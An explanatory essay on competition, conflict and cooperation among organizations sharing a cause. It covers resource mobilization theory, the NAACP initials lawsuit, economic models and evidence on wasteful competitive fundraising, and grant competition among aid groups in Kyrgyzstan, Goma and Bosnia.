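# Competition, Infighting and Credit-Claiming Among Organizations That Share a Cause

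## What rival organizations compete for, and when competition turns hostile

Social movements rarely consist of a single organization. In the American civil rights movement of the 1960s, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) all worked for the same broad change. The environmental and peace movements also included many organizations. Such groups need money, volunteers, news coverage, access to officials and a reputation for getting results, and because they want the same change, they tend to seek these from the same people. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have studied the resulting rivalry.

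Organizations compete when they seek the same scarce support, and they are in conflict when one attacks the other or its legitimacy. Many movement organizations compete for years without conflict, and some even rent or lend each other their mailing lists.

In *Social Movement Industries*, the American sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy (1979) wrote that organizations with similar goals "ought" to cooperate, yet they compete for whatever their shared pool of sympathizers can give. The working paper, which appeared in print in 1980, sets out conditions under which this competition stays quiet, becomes openly hostile or gives way to cooperation.

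### The basic terms

In a hypothetical country, many houses still get their water through lead pipes, and four organizations want all of the pipes replaced. Safe Taps mails appeals to half a million households and asks for twenty dollars a year. The Parents' Water League has local chapters that meet in members' kitchens. The Pipe Law Centre employs six lawyers, has no members and relies on grants. The Copper Brigade blockades waterworks. Its members leave every other group when they join, and they give it their evenings and a tenth of their wages.

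Each of the four is a social movement organization (SMO), a formal organization that adopts a movement's goals and works to carry them out. Together they make up a social movement industry, which consists of all the organizations that pursue broadly the same goal, by analogy with firms that sell similar products. The social movement sector consists of all such industries in a society, so it also includes the country's peace groups and groups that campaign on abortion. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) defines the movement itself as only a set of opinions in the population in favor of a change. A movement in this sense can exist without any organizations, and its industry can grow while opinion does not change.

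The boundaries between industries are a matter of judgment. Economists can speak of a furniture industry or a chair industry, and groups that want to liberalize abortion law can likewise count as their own industry or as part of the women's movement.

A nurse who thinks the lead pipes should be replaced is an adherent, meaning that she agrees with the goal. When she mails twenty dollars to Safe Taps, she becomes its constituent, someone who gives an organization money, time or other support. If her own house has copper pipes, McCarthy and Zald would call her a conscience constituent, because she supports the cause without standing to gain from it. If she never meets another supporter, she is also an isolated constituent, connected to the organization only through the mail and the news.

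Safe Taps and the League are inclusive organizations. They ask little of members and let them belong to other groups, so the nurse can support both in the same year. The Copper Brigade is an exclusive organization. It demands heavy commitment and discourages outside ties, so the League loses her if she joins the Brigade.

### From grievances to resources

These terms come from an approach that McCarthy and Zald called resource mobilization. American sociologists of the 1960s and early 1970s had explained movements mainly by discontent. The most influential accounts, by Ted Gurr, by Neil Smelser, and by Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, differed in other ways but agreed that people first come to share a grievance and a belief about its cause, and that a movement arises afterwards. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald recall in *Social Movements* that the turbulence after 1960 surprised many sociologists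 and prompted new theories. By 1977 McCarthy and Zald could cite several studies that had found little or no relation between how deprived people were and whether they protested.

They concluded that grievance explains less than their colleagues supposed. They assumed that nearly every society has enough discontent to feed a movement, but not always people with the means to organize it. Sometimes the organizers even come before the complaint. During the fight over Medicare, the American public health insurance program for the elderly, the American Medical Association claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, gathered senior citizens into groups to press for the bill only after that, when it was already before Congress. The elderly did need money for medical care, but these groups did not grow directly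 out of that need.

The approach also draws on a problem described by the economist Mancur Olson. If the government replaces the lead pipes, everyone drinks clean water, including people who gave nothing, so few individuals will contribute to the campaign on their own initiative. Somebody has to collect money and labor, make it easier to take part, and offer participants something that bystanders do not get, such as company or a salary. That work takes an organization, which needs money to keep running. McCarthy and Zald therefore assume that an SMO, once formed, behaves as though its survival were the primary goal. On this assumption, the League and Safe Taps can be rivals even if everyone in both cares only about lead.

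McCarthy and Zald expect the sector to grow with a society's discretionary wealth, because households give to causes out of what is left after food and rent. New organizations should form to compete for the extra money, but older ones should have an advantage because they already have fundraising operations and a familiar name. As an industry becomes more crowded, newcomers should choose narrower goals and strategies. Their example is George Wiley, who presented his National Welfare Rights Organization as a group for Black welfare recipients, apparently in part because other civil rights organizations had already claimed other parts of the cause.

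Donors who give by mail cannot inspect the work they have paid for, so an organization that depends on them has to keep telling them how much it achieves per dollar. McCarthy and Zald expect such an organization to spend a larger share of its income on advertising.

They called all this a partial theory. It treats relations among authorities, organizations and onlookers as largely constant, and it is based mostly on left-wing American organizations.

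### When competition becomes conflict

Zald and McCarthy proposed fourteen hypotheses in their paper on social movement industries but tested none of them. They gave an argument for each and usually illustrated it with a case or two, though the cases vary a good deal in quality. Other scholars later did some of the testing. For instance, Soule and King (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, found that competition led protest organizations to specialize.

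They first conjecture that conflict between organizations with similar goals should increase when donors have less money they can easily spare. Safe Taps and the League can both grow in good years by finding new donors, but in bad years one grows mainly at the other's expense.

Scarcity should hurt most where membership is exclusive. Most constituents of inclusive groups divide their loyalty among several groups, and a person who has given to one cause becomes more likely to give to another, so one organization's gain need not be another's loss. An exclusive organization puts great effort into shaping each member, and all of that effort is lost when the member leaves. Zald and McCarthy therefore expect the danger of conflict to rise as more exclusive organizations compete for a limited pool of recruits. Their example is the lethal feud in the 1960s between the Black Muslims and the Organization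 of Afro-American Unity, which Malcolm X founded after leaving them. Unions can fight almost as hard where only one of them can represent a workforce, because the loser has to leave. This made the contest between the United Farm Workers and the Teamsters in California so bitter.

Competition also depends on how varied the supporters are. A mixed public gives rise to a mixed set of organizations, and inclusive groups specialize to suit different supporters, one by suing, another by lobbying, another by marching. An organization that widens its own range can gain new rivals. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had until then litigated over free speech and related rights, took up the Vietnam War, the Nixon administration, women's rights and abortion. It gained tens of thousands of members by mail and began competing with the National Organization for Women and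 several antiwar groups. Little open conflict followed, which Zald and McCarthy attribute to the money then flowing into movements. The ACLU later lost many of the new members when it defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois.

Recruits to exclusive groups seem to resemble everyone else until they join, and they form their convictions inside the group. Exclusive groups therefore differ from one another more because of what happens within them than because of what the public wanted beforehand.

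Rivalry is sharper when organizations compete for institutional grants. Zald and McCarthy expect institutional funding, once publicly known, to increase conflict among inclusive organizations. The contest is close to zero-sum because there are only a handful of funders with fixed budgets, and publicity lets the losers see who won. They based this expectation on Ronald Lawson's research on tenants' groups in New York City, where new institutional money brought more competition and a greater variety of organizations, and groups without access to the money attacked the legitimacy of groups that had it. They declined to extend the claim to exclusive organizations.

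Of Zald and McCarthy's conjectures, the one most relevant to public feuds is that two organizations seeking the same audience become more hostile as they move apart on how much must change and by what means. Suppose the water ministry invites Safe Taps to advise on a twenty-year pipe replacement plan and ignores the Copper Brigade, which wants every pipe removed within two years. Officials generally prefer the group that asks for less, and their recognition makes that group a legitimate spokesman. This gives the Brigade a reason to denounce Safe Taps as a sellout. Safe Taps can look even more respectable to the ministry by hitting back, though this deepens the quarrel, and it sometimes gains respectability even if it stays silent.

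This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Firms with very different products leave each other alone, and McCarthy and Zald had themselves endorsed the view that the most similar organizations compete hardest for resources. The proviso about the audience partly resolves the conflict, because a group that differs from another is a threat only when both appeal to the same people. It is then telling those people that the other group is wrong.

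### What holds rivals together

By this reasoning, movement organizations should quarrel more than they do. Zald and McCarthy devote about half the paper to explaining why they don't quarrel more.

Task specialization is the most important of their reasons. Organizations with different but compatible specialties can reach domain agreements, understandings about who does which task or serves which area. The Pipe Law Centre has legal skills that the League would find expensive to copy, and the League has chapters whose members the lawyers could never assemble. Zald and McCarthy cite the NAACP's legal defense of CORE members arrested on the Freedom Rides, but they only "suspect" that the SCLC had a similar arrangement with the ACLU and the NAACP's former legal arm.

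Repression should also push organizations together, at least when it threatens the existence of several at once. When the University of California at Berkeley tried to restrict political organizing on campus in 1964, three Republican student groups joined a united front with a wide range of left-wing groups. A vigorous opposing movement also makes alliances easier to build.

Having directors or members in common also restrains hostility between organizations. Someone who sits on the boards of both Safe Taps and the League hears each group's plans and has good reason to discourage conflict, so more shared directors should mean more cooperation. Zald and McCarthy knew of no systematic study of such boards. Overlapping memberships should have a similar but less direct effect. About 30 percent of the members of Common Cause, a group for political reform, also belonged to the League of Women Voters,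 and many organizations that recruited by mail kept fewer than half their members from one year to the next. A leader who already loses that many members each year would be unwise to insult a group that nearly a third of the membership also supports.

A foundation makes conflict more likely when it picks one proposal out of many, and cooperation more likely when it pays for a coalition. For big joint events such as marches, Zald and McCarthy expect the dominant organization to carry more than its proportional share of the cost. They also conjecture that bitterness after a split depends on how exclusive the membership is and how closely the groups are tied to other organizations. The founders of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had lost a series of arguments over tactics inside the Sierra Club. They left without acrimony, and the Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list.

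Rival organizations don't usually merge. Zald and McCarthy, with the political scientist James Q. Wilson in mind, write that a manager who thinks one large organization would be cheaper than four small ones is naive about how strongly leaders want their own organizations to continue. They add that a movement may do better with several organizations, because variety lets people try new tactics and gives the authorities no single target.

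### The dispute over the initials "NAACP"

Zald and McCarthy illustrated the effect of shrinking resources with a quarrel then in the newspapers between the NAACP and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. Two court opinions later documented the quarrel in detail.

Donors could not deduct gifts to the NAACP because it lobbied, so the NAACP set up the Fund as a separate corporation for its legal work. On October 9, 1939, the NAACP's board granted the Fund "permission for the use of the initials." For years the two shared directors, offices and staff, and when a donation reached the wrong account, they exchanged checks.

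In May 1957 the Fund's board barred anyone from serving both the Fund and the NAACP. Zald and McCarthy attribute the separation to pressure from the tax authorities. Judge Jackson (1983), in *NAACP v. NAACP Leg. Defense & Educ. Fund*, treated taxes as a secondary reason. He described the separation mainly as a defense against Southern officials. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, these officials were demanding both groups' financial records and membership lists in the hope of disabling the groups.

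Tension between the NAACP and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund was visible by 1960. Liaison committees met, and in 1962 one produced a joint statement urging accommodation, but the two organizations were raising money in increasingly similar ways. *NAACP v. NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc.* (Bazelon, 1985), a federal appeals court opinion from Washington, records that the NAACP began competing directly for tax-exempt gifts in 1965 through a new Special Contribution Fund. The Legal Defense Fund, which had relied on large corporate and foundation grants, broadened its appeal to small donors. Each side also accused the other of manipulating the press over who deserved credit for civil rights advances.

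In July 1965 the NAACP's board resolved that the Fund must change its name or rejoin the NAACP, and that otherwise the NAACP should sue. Two months later the board removed the threat as "impolitic." The Fund refused a further request in February 1966, and the NAACP did not press the matter for almost thirteen years. The two organizations were still rivals, and in the 1970s they quarreled over which deserved more of the acclaim on the twentieth anniversary of *Brown*.

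The NAACP reopened the question of whether the NAACP Legal Defense Fund could use its name in December 1978, revoked its permission in June 1979 and sued in May 1982. In *NAACP v. NAACP LDF Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion*, the Fund's lawyers argued that the NAACP had created and named the Fund without reserving any right to take the name back.

Jackson ruled for the NAACP in March 1983. He read the 1939 resolution as a license that the NAACP could revoke, and reasoned that the board would have been less generous if it had foreseen that the Fund would compete with the NAACP for contributions and acclaim. He also thought donors would probably keep confusing the two organizations, since even sophisticated donors had. That June he ordered the Fund to stop using the NAACP's initials within two years.

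The appeals court reversed him on January 25, 1985. Judge Bazelon relied on laches, the rule that a claimant who waits unreasonably long can lose the right to a remedy. The NAACP had known that the Fund was using the initials but let years pass without suing. Relying on that silence, the Fund had spent, by the court's count, more than eleven million dollars since 1957 on soliciting contributions under the name.

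In its petition to the Supreme Court (October Term 1984), the NAACP denied that it had threatened to sue the Fund before 1979 and warned that the appeals ruling endangered any owner who lets an affiliate use its name. The ruling remained good authority, and twenty years later the same appeals court quoted it on delay in *Pro-Football, Inc. v. Harjo* (text on FindLaw).

A footnote in Bazelon's opinion explains why the initials "NAACP" could be worth a lawsuit. Contributors often cannot verify what a nonprofit does with their money, so they rely on the reputation attached to its name. The footnote draws on trademark law, but McCarthy and Zald make the same point about people who donate by mail. The ruling also gave movement organizations a reason to fight early, because the NAACP lost on appeal for having stayed silent so long. Jackson had attributed that silence to reluctance to antagonize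 an old ally.

The dispute is weaker evidence about the effects of shrinking resources than Zald and McCarthy suggest. They gave no figures for the decline in civil rights money, and the rivalry over funds and credit was already serious in the mid-1960s, in a decade when, by their own earlier account, money for movements was growing. Scarcity may help explain why the NAACP returned to the matter in 1978, but not how the quarrel began. Zald and McCarthy's expectations about shared directors and distinct tasks fit the dates better. The boards separated in 1957, tension showed by 1960, and fundraising rivalry worsened as each organization moved into the other's territory. Jackson adds that the leaders who had kept the peace died, retired or, in one case, joined the Supreme Court.

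The events of 1957 also complicate the conjecture about repression. Southern officials endangered both organizations, and the two cut their formal ties because their opponents could use those ties against them.

### Conviction, identity and the market analogy

The main objection to all this is that people join movements out of belief, and many come to regard a particular organization as part of who they are, whereas someone buying a chair does not much care which firm made it. Members of the Copper Brigade may despise Safe Taps because they think a twenty-year plan will poison another generation of children. Describing that as a struggle for market share misses what the quarrel is about. Even the fight over the initials was partly this kind of quarrel, since the anniversary of *Brown* raised the question of whose victory it had been.

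Zald and McCarthy conceded much of this. They wrote that both economists and sociologists have a "bloodless conception" of how organizations deal with one another, and that organizations may in fact wish each other dead. They acknowledged that movement leaders often compete for symbolic dominance, the power to define what the movement is about, and that a full account would also require studying culture and language.

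Defenders of the resource approach could reply that it holds conviction constant, rather than denying it, to see what else changes. Tax rules, separate boards and a shared list of donors explain much of why two organizations with the same convictions and a common history ended up in court, which belief alone would not explain. But the approach is better at explaining why rivals compete than how much they come to hate each other, because the conjectures that deal most directly with rancor, those about exclusive membership and about distance over goals and tactics, already depend on what members believe and how much they have given up for those beliefs.

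In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) observes that much research on varied movement organizations takes a shared movement identity for granted, and argues that specialization can produce one. In the lead-pipe case, the lawyers at the Pipe Law Centre and the parents in the League might come to see themselves as one movement because each group does work the other cannot. The Copper Brigade would be harder to bring in, since it asks its members to give up the other groups.

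## Competition for individual donors and the cost of fundraising

Suppose Safe Taps and the Parents' Water League both campaign against lead pipes, and Safe Taps mails an appeal that costs a dollar a letter and brings in two dollars on average. The mailing is worthwhile for Safe Taps. But if most of the money comes from people who would otherwise have given to the League, the campaign against lead pipes has spent a dollar a letter mainly to move donations from one group to the other. The League then has good reason to mail its own appeal to win the money back. Each mailing raises more than it costs the group that sends it, but together they can leave the cause with less money than if neither group had mailed anything.

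### Rose-Ackerman's model

Rose-Ackerman (1982) built a formal model of this worry in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*. At the time, American states were regulating charitable solicitation, and private watchdogs were rating charities by what they spent on it.

In her model, donors learn about a charity only if it sends them a brochure, and a brochure costs every charity the same. Charities are spread along a single line, which she calls ideology. Each donor has a favorite point on the line and likes a charity less the farther it is from that point. Managers never change their charity's position and decide only how many brochures to send. They try to raise as much as possible after mailing costs, assuming that other charities won't change what they do.

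A manager writes first to the people likely to give most and then works down the list, so the average gift per brochure falls as the mailing grows. If the charity writes to a share *a* of a population *m*, receives an average of *x* per brochure and pays *v* for each one, its net revenue is *am*(*x* − *v*). Its fundraising share, the part of its receipts spent on fundraising, is *v*/*x*. If a brochure costs $1, the fundraising share is 20 percent when the average gift per brochure is $5 and 80 percent when it is $1.25. The manager stops when one more brochure would bring in less than it costs. The last few brochures barely cover their cost, but the charity still has a surplus from the generous people at the top of the list.

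That surplus attracts newcomers, and Rose-Ackerman assumes that anyone can found a charity at any point on the line. The first entrants may do some good, because they reach people no charity had written to, or people who prefer the newcomer's position and give more. Once most households have brochures from charities close to their own views, another mailing mainly takes gifts from those charities. The money left for services peaks at some number of charities, but entry continues past that number because each founder counts what the new charity will receive and ignores what the others will lose. Rose-Ackerman compares this to a crowded highway, where drivers consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause everyone else.

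New charities keep entering until the newest one spends nearly everything it raises on fundraising. Since newcomers can settle anywhere on the line, the older charities end up spending nearly everything on fundraising too, and the public gets many tiny charities that provide very little. Economists welcome competition that drives profits to zero in an ordinary market, but among charities the same process is pure waste, because the surplus left after fundraising pays for their services.

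In a second version of Rose-Ackerman's model, brochures state last year's fundraising share, and donors avoid charities with a high one. Managers who look ahead then send fewer brochures, but people keep founding charities unless donors assume that new ones are especially costly. The system can also become unstable, because a charity that loses a few gifts reports a higher share the next year and loses more, while a large charity's low share helps it grow larger.

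Donors seem to respond to such costs when they can see them. Meer's *Effects of the Price of Charitable Giving* studied DonorsChoose.org, where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects, and found that a project was less likely to reach its target when overhead took more of each dollar. But donors often cannot see the costs. Paskalev and Yildirim (2014), in *A Theory of Outsourced Fundraising*, note that charities frequently hire professional solicitors whose commissions exceed half of all donations, and they list donors' ignorance among the conditions under which such a contract can benefit a charity.

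Rose-Ackerman did not claim that real charities are close to her extreme case. Founders are scarce, and many donors are loyal to names they know, which is also why organizations fought in court over the initials "NAACP". These barriers to entry leave money for services, but they also keep out charities with unusual aims. She saw no reason to think the existing barriers strike the right balance.

### A worked contest

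The waste can occur even when the number of groups is fixed, as the following contest illustrates. The contest is not from Rose-Ackerman's paper.

Suppose donors will give a fixed sum *D* of $1 million a year to replace lead pipes, whatever anyone does. Safe Taps and three identical rivals appeal for it, and each group's share of the gifts equals its share of all fundraising spending. If each spends $10,000, each receives $250,000. One more dollar spent on appeals would bring a group about $18.75, all of which would otherwise have gone to the other three, so every group has reason to spend more.

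The incentive weakens as total spending rises, and it disappears when an extra dollar spent on appeals brings in exactly one dollar. If one group spends *f* and all of them together spend *F*, the extra dollar brings in *D*(*F* − *f*)/*F*². Setting this equal to 1, with *n* identical groups and therefore *F* = *nf*, gives

*f* = *D*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

When two groups compete for $1 million in donations, they spend $250,000 each on fundraising and leave $500,000 for programs. Four groups spend $187,500 each, or $750,000 together, and leave $250,000. In general, *n* groups competing for *D* dollars leave *D*/*n* for programs, so ten groups would leave only $100,000. A group that cut its own mailing would lose more in gifts than it saved in postage, so the groups are not being careless when they spend this much.

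Even if appeals increase total giving, programs gain only when some appeals bring in more new money than they cost. Suppose each dollar a group spends on appeals also brings it 50 cents that nobody would otherwise have given. This lowers the net cost of appeals, so all four groups double their spending, and the extra appeals use up all the new money. In the last two rows of the table, the first $100,000 that each group spends brings in two new dollars per dollar, and any further spending only shifts gifts among the groups.

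| Four groups | Total gifts | Cost of appeals | Left for programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pot | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Each appeal dollar adds 50 cents | $1,750,000 | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| First $100,000 per group adds $2 per dollar | $1,800,000 | $750,000 | $1,050,000 |
| The same, but every group stops at $100,000 | $1,800,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |

The fundraising in the third row is worthwhile overall, but $350,000 of the spending is still wasted. Charities can therefore spend too much on appeals even when the appeals create some new giving.

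### Do appeals create giving or divert it?

Laboratory experiments mostly point to diversion. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) cite nine that found that an incentive or opportunity to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. They reasonably doubt that laboratory giving resembles ordinary giving. Participants typically decide in one sitting, with a small sum and the charities side by side, so they can easily treat the money for charity as fixed.

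Evidence from real donations is more mixed. Meer found that a DonorsChoose project was less likely to reach its funding target when it faced more competition. However, a longer list of teachers' requests could still raise more money in total, even if each request had a lower chance of being funded.

The best evidence that appeals can raise total giving comes from disasters. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, studied appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, through which British aid charities raise money jointly after catastrophes abroad. The data covered 107,559 people with Charities Aid Foundation accounts and six appeals between June 2009 and July 2014 (Civil Society, *Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study*). The effects of an appeal lasted 20 weeks. Giving to the disaster rose, and no later fall offset the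 rise. Gifts to other charities also rose at first and then fell below their usual level, so people gave to their other causes earlier but did not give them less overall.

This timing may explain why charities often believe that a big appeal has taken donations from them. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, The Independent reported on a study of 100 leading British charities, in which one in three said that gifts from individuals had fallen, and three-quarters of those blamed the tsunami. A charity that checks its accounts some weeks after an appeal will see the dip and may never have noticed the earlier rise. But timing cannot explain everything. In a survey that the newspaper also cites, 81 percent of people had given to the tsunami appeal, but only 13 percent said that the gift was on top of their normal giving.

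Deryugina and Marx used data that didn't depend on anyone's recollection. They combined American tax records for 2002 to 2017 with the paths of 327 tornadoes that had each killed at least one person, and looked at zip codes in the same state but more than 20 miles from the path. Residents there had suffered no damage, and nobody can predict a tornado, so an unusual rise in their giving was probably a response to it. Donations rose by $2.21 million for each death, with a standard error of $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or above $4 million. Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death, and charities near the donors showed no significant loss. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the increase at only a little over $1 million per death, but could reject the possibility that more than 16 percent of it had come from other charities.

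Both disaster studies make it hard to believe that people set aside a fixed sum for charity and divide it up. They are less informative about Safe Taps's routine mailing, because a disaster creates a new need and fills the news, whereas the danger from lead pipes is no greater when the letter arrives. News may also prompt more donations than letters do. In its *UK Giving Report 2026*, the Charities Aid Foundation found that people attributed 11 percent of donations to something they had seen in the news or on social media, 3 percent to an email from a charity and 2 percent to postal appeals.

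*Do Nonprofits Engage in Excessive Fundraising?* (Gayle 2024) estimated the waste in routine fundraising from the tax returns of 4,715 American nonprofits between 2008 and 2018. It compared their spending with a calculated social optimum that counts what donors learn from fundraising as a benefit and the gifts that rivals lose as a cost. Where two or more of the nonprofits shared a zip code, 29 percent of their fundraising spending was excessive on average. Nonprofits that were alone in their zip code spent too little, by about 21 percent of their actual spending. The ratios that watchdogs use were a poor guide to overspending, since about 73 percent of the overspenders put less than a tenth of their donations into fundraising.

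In Gayle's model, one nonprofit's appeals necessarily take gifts from every rival in its zip code. His 29 percent is therefore an estimate of how costly this diversion is if donors behave as he assumes, and it is not a test of whether they do.

### Agreements to spend less

Rivals that waste money on appeals could agree to send fewer. Suppose the two groups in the contest above each cut their spending on appeals from $250,000 to $62,500. Each would then have $437,500 for pipes instead of $250,000. But if one of them secretly spends $187,500, it collects three-quarters of the gifts and keeps $562,500 after costs, while the group that honored the agreement is left with $187,500.

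Two groups that expect to meet again every year might still keep the agreement. A group that cheats gains $125,000 once, but loses $187,500 in every later year if the agreement then collapses. The agreement is more fragile when members cannot observe one another's mailings or when one of them is desperate for money this year. It also does not bind newcomers, who can easily win donors because those donors are receiving few letters.

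Gayle likewise expects each nonprofit to be tempted to renege, and suggests that an independent institution may have to enforce the agreement. He cites *Brothers in Alms?* (2014), in which Gani Aldashev, Marco Marini and Thierry Verdier examined which kinds of donor markets allow such agreements to last. In his own calculations, excess spending disappeared when all the nonprofits in a zip code set their budgets together, but some remained when only those in the same sector did so, because nonprofits in different sectors, such as museums and hospitals, compete for the same households.

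United Way, a network of more than 1,800 local fundraising organizations, comes close to the broad arrangement. It collects gifts mainly through payroll deductions and divides them among charities as different as the American Cancer Society and the Girl Scouts, which usually agree not to raise money during its campaign. Rose-Ackerman thought such funds were a realistic compromise and preferred them to the two obvious regulations. Forcing charities to publish their fundraising shares would not stop new ones from entering, and a legal cap would be hard to enforce because the share depends on donors' responses as well as the charity's actions. Her reservation was that donors to a united fund must accept the whole package of charities. A fund with real monopoly power could deny money to charities that most donors find odd, so she wanted its admission rules watched closely.

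In Britain the Disasters Emergency Committee does something similar for emergencies overseas, and official guidance for charities, *Fundraising for an emergency*, suggests passing money to its appeals. The appeals that increased total giving in *Lift and Shift* were joint ones, so they may be weak evidence of what the same charities would have achieved by sending competing mailings.

### From charities to advocacy groups

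The argument that competitive fundraising is wasteful is in one respect stronger for a social movement than for charities in general. In a third version of her model, Rose-Ackerman assumes that donors care where the money raised by an appeal comes from. They are pleased if it comes out of other people's private spending or from charities they dislike, but gain little if it comes from a charity they value almost as much. She concludes that donors will tolerate much more fundraising by a charity that appeals to a broad and varied public than by one whose donors all see the same other charities as close substitutes for it. Groups that mail to one movement's known sympathizers are charities of the second kind.

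Rose-Ackerman's brochures only inform donors that a charity exists and what it is like, but an advocacy appeal, such as a letter about lead in the water, may also persuade readers who never donate. Part of the appeal's cost is then spending on campaigning, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as waste. Because appeals can persuade, rivals can compete through what they say as well as how much they mail, for instance by making more drastic demands.

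The reasoning in these studies applies to advocacy groups better than the numbers do. Gayle compared seven sectors and found the lowest average excess in civil rights and advocacy, at 31.6 percent of fundraising spending for organizations with local rivals, against 46.65 percent in the arts. But he treats each zip code as a separate market, and his advocacy groups include the Center for American Progress, a national policy organization whose donors and rivals extend well beyond its zip code. The tornado study counts only gifts that donors deducted from their taxes, so it omits gifts to lobbying groups, such as the NAACP, that cannot offer the deduction.

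More direct evidence comes from *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, in which Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues compared gifts to the American Red Cross with political donations in federal election records. In the six weeks after a disaster abroad, gifts to the Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent and political donations fell by 18.8 percent. We can't tell from these figures how many dollars moved, because they are percentages of different totals, and giving to a candidate differs somewhat from giving to a cause. Still, if supporters of advocacy groups behave like political donors, Safe Taps may lose more donations in a bad month to an earthquake than to the League, and no agreement among the lead-pipe groups would prevent that.

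## Competition for grants from foundations and governments

Safe Taps can lose a hundred of its mail donors with little effect on its income, but if it depended on one foundation grant, it might have to close when the foundation stopped funding it. Many organizations depend heavily on one institution. In 1995 the aid group CARE-USA got 62 percent of its revenue from contracts with the American government, and Save the Children-USA got 54 percent. Zald and McCarthy observe that raising money from individuals takes a talent for public relations, while winning grants takes a talent for designing programs.

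### Why grantees hide failure

Suppose a foundation gives the Parents' Water League $100,000 to hand out water filters for one year and will then decide whether to renew the grant. The League hires staff and rents an office, and it needs a renewal to recover these costs. Three other groups have offered to do the same work. After eight months, the League's organizers learn that most families have stopped using the filters. The foundation does not know this because it relies on the League's reports.

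If admitting the problem lowers the League's chance of renewal from 90 to 40 percent, it costs the League $50,000 in expected income. The loss would be smaller if no other group were competing for the money, because the foundation would then have to fix the project with the League or abandon it. It would also be smaller under a five-year grant, which would give the League time to correct the mistake before the foundation decided on renewal. For the same reasons, the League will be tempted to propose whatever the foundation currently favors and to withhold its data from Safe Taps, which could use them in a rival bid.

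Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the foundation) pays an agent whose work it cannot fully observe. In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) applied the idea to international aid. They argued that each additional organization in a field makes all the others less secure, and that competitive bidding for short, renewable contracts rewards behavior that harms the projects. They attributed this behavior to well-meaning people responding sensibly to bad incentives. They also thought many scholars were too optimistic in treating the growth in international nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), from about 1,000 in 1960 to 5,500 in 1996, as a sign of a healthy global civil society.

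### Kyrgyzstan, Goma and Bosnia

In the 1990s Western governments and development banks hired companies to draft economic laws for Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic. The contracts typically ran for one year, and donors often asked Kyrgyz officials whether to renew them, so a company that complained about those officials put its contract at risk. Foreign advisers had drafted 55 percent of the bills under consideration in spring 1998, but Kyrgyz politicians rewrote many such bills to protect their own interests. One draft tax code had two personal tax rates, but the version that became law in 1996 had six and many exemptions, and tax revenue fell. The American aid agency USAID nevertheless renewed the contractor's project in 2001 for the eighth year in a row. Among dozens of projects, Cooley and Ron found only one that a contractor had ended because officials would not cooperate.

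The donors' contractors also kept their work from one another. Three of them drafted separate plans for pension reform, and each spent six months gathering data that they could have collected together. When donors disagreed about whether to break up the state energy company, Kyrgyz officials stalled, and a law first proposed in 1995 was not ready until 2000.

The contractors in Kyrgyzstan were businesses, so it is not very surprising that they protected their income. The refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, are a harder test of the theory because the organizations there were charities. About 800,000 Rwandans, most of them Hutu, lived in these camps after the genocide of 1994. About 200 relief organizations competed for more than a billion dollars' worth of contracts, many of them from the UN refugee agency. Contracts in war relief usually lasted three to six months.

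The Hutu forces responsible for the genocide had regrouped near Goma. They recruited refugees, sold some of the relief goods and used the camps as bases for attacks on Rwanda. Cooley and Ron drew on 35 discussions with staff of one respected charity, which they call "Refugee Help." Many of its staff recognized that their aid was helping killers, but the charity never held an internal debate or wrote a position paper about it. At the peak of the crisis, fees from its Goma contracts covered 13 percent of its headquarters costs. Managers recalled that visitors from headquarters asked mostly about contracts.

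Refugee Help could have organized a joint threat to stop distributing food unless someone drove the militants out. The threat would have worked only if the other charities joined it, and any of them could profit by refusing. During one security crisis, another relief group signaled that it would take over Refugee Help's contract if the charity paused distribution even temporarily. Staff concluded that leaving would achieve nothing, since the other groups would carry on.

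Competition was only one reason for this silence. Officials at Refugee Help also mentioned the frantic pace of work and the fear of violence from Hutu extremists, and the charity was keeping thousands of people alive. Cooley and Ron concede that it might have stayed in any case. They claim only that it might have protested more with fewer rivals.

The outcome in Bosnia was also bad, but for a somewhat different reason, since there was little bidding for contracts. Under the Geneva Conventions, the International Committee of the Red Cross inspected prisoner-of-war camps. Its delegates insisted on seeing every part of a camp, interviewed prisoners in private, and registered them so that nobody could secretly kill a prisoner who had talked. After war broke out in 1992, UN peacekeepers and a European Community monitoring mission began visiting camps too. Critics were blaming the peacekeepers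 for failing to stop ethnic cleansing, and the European mission was nearly irrelevant, so both wanted to show donors and the public that they were useful. Neither trained its staff in prison inspection or registered the prisoners they met.

Camp commanders in Bosnia preferred the less demanding inspectors. When the Red Cross asked for access, they often replied, sometimes falsely, that the UN or the Europeans had already been there. Competition made charities in Goma afraid to protest, while in Bosnia it let the commanders choose who inspected them. A water ministry that wants a campaign group to approve its pipe plan could do the same by consulting whichever group asks the fewest questions.

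### How far the cases support the theory

The three cases come from different regions and kinds of work, which makes it less likely that one local culture explains them all. But Cooley and Ron did not include a case where organizations had long contracts or few rivals, so they could not show that such organizations behave better. They acknowledged that three cases are not conclusive.

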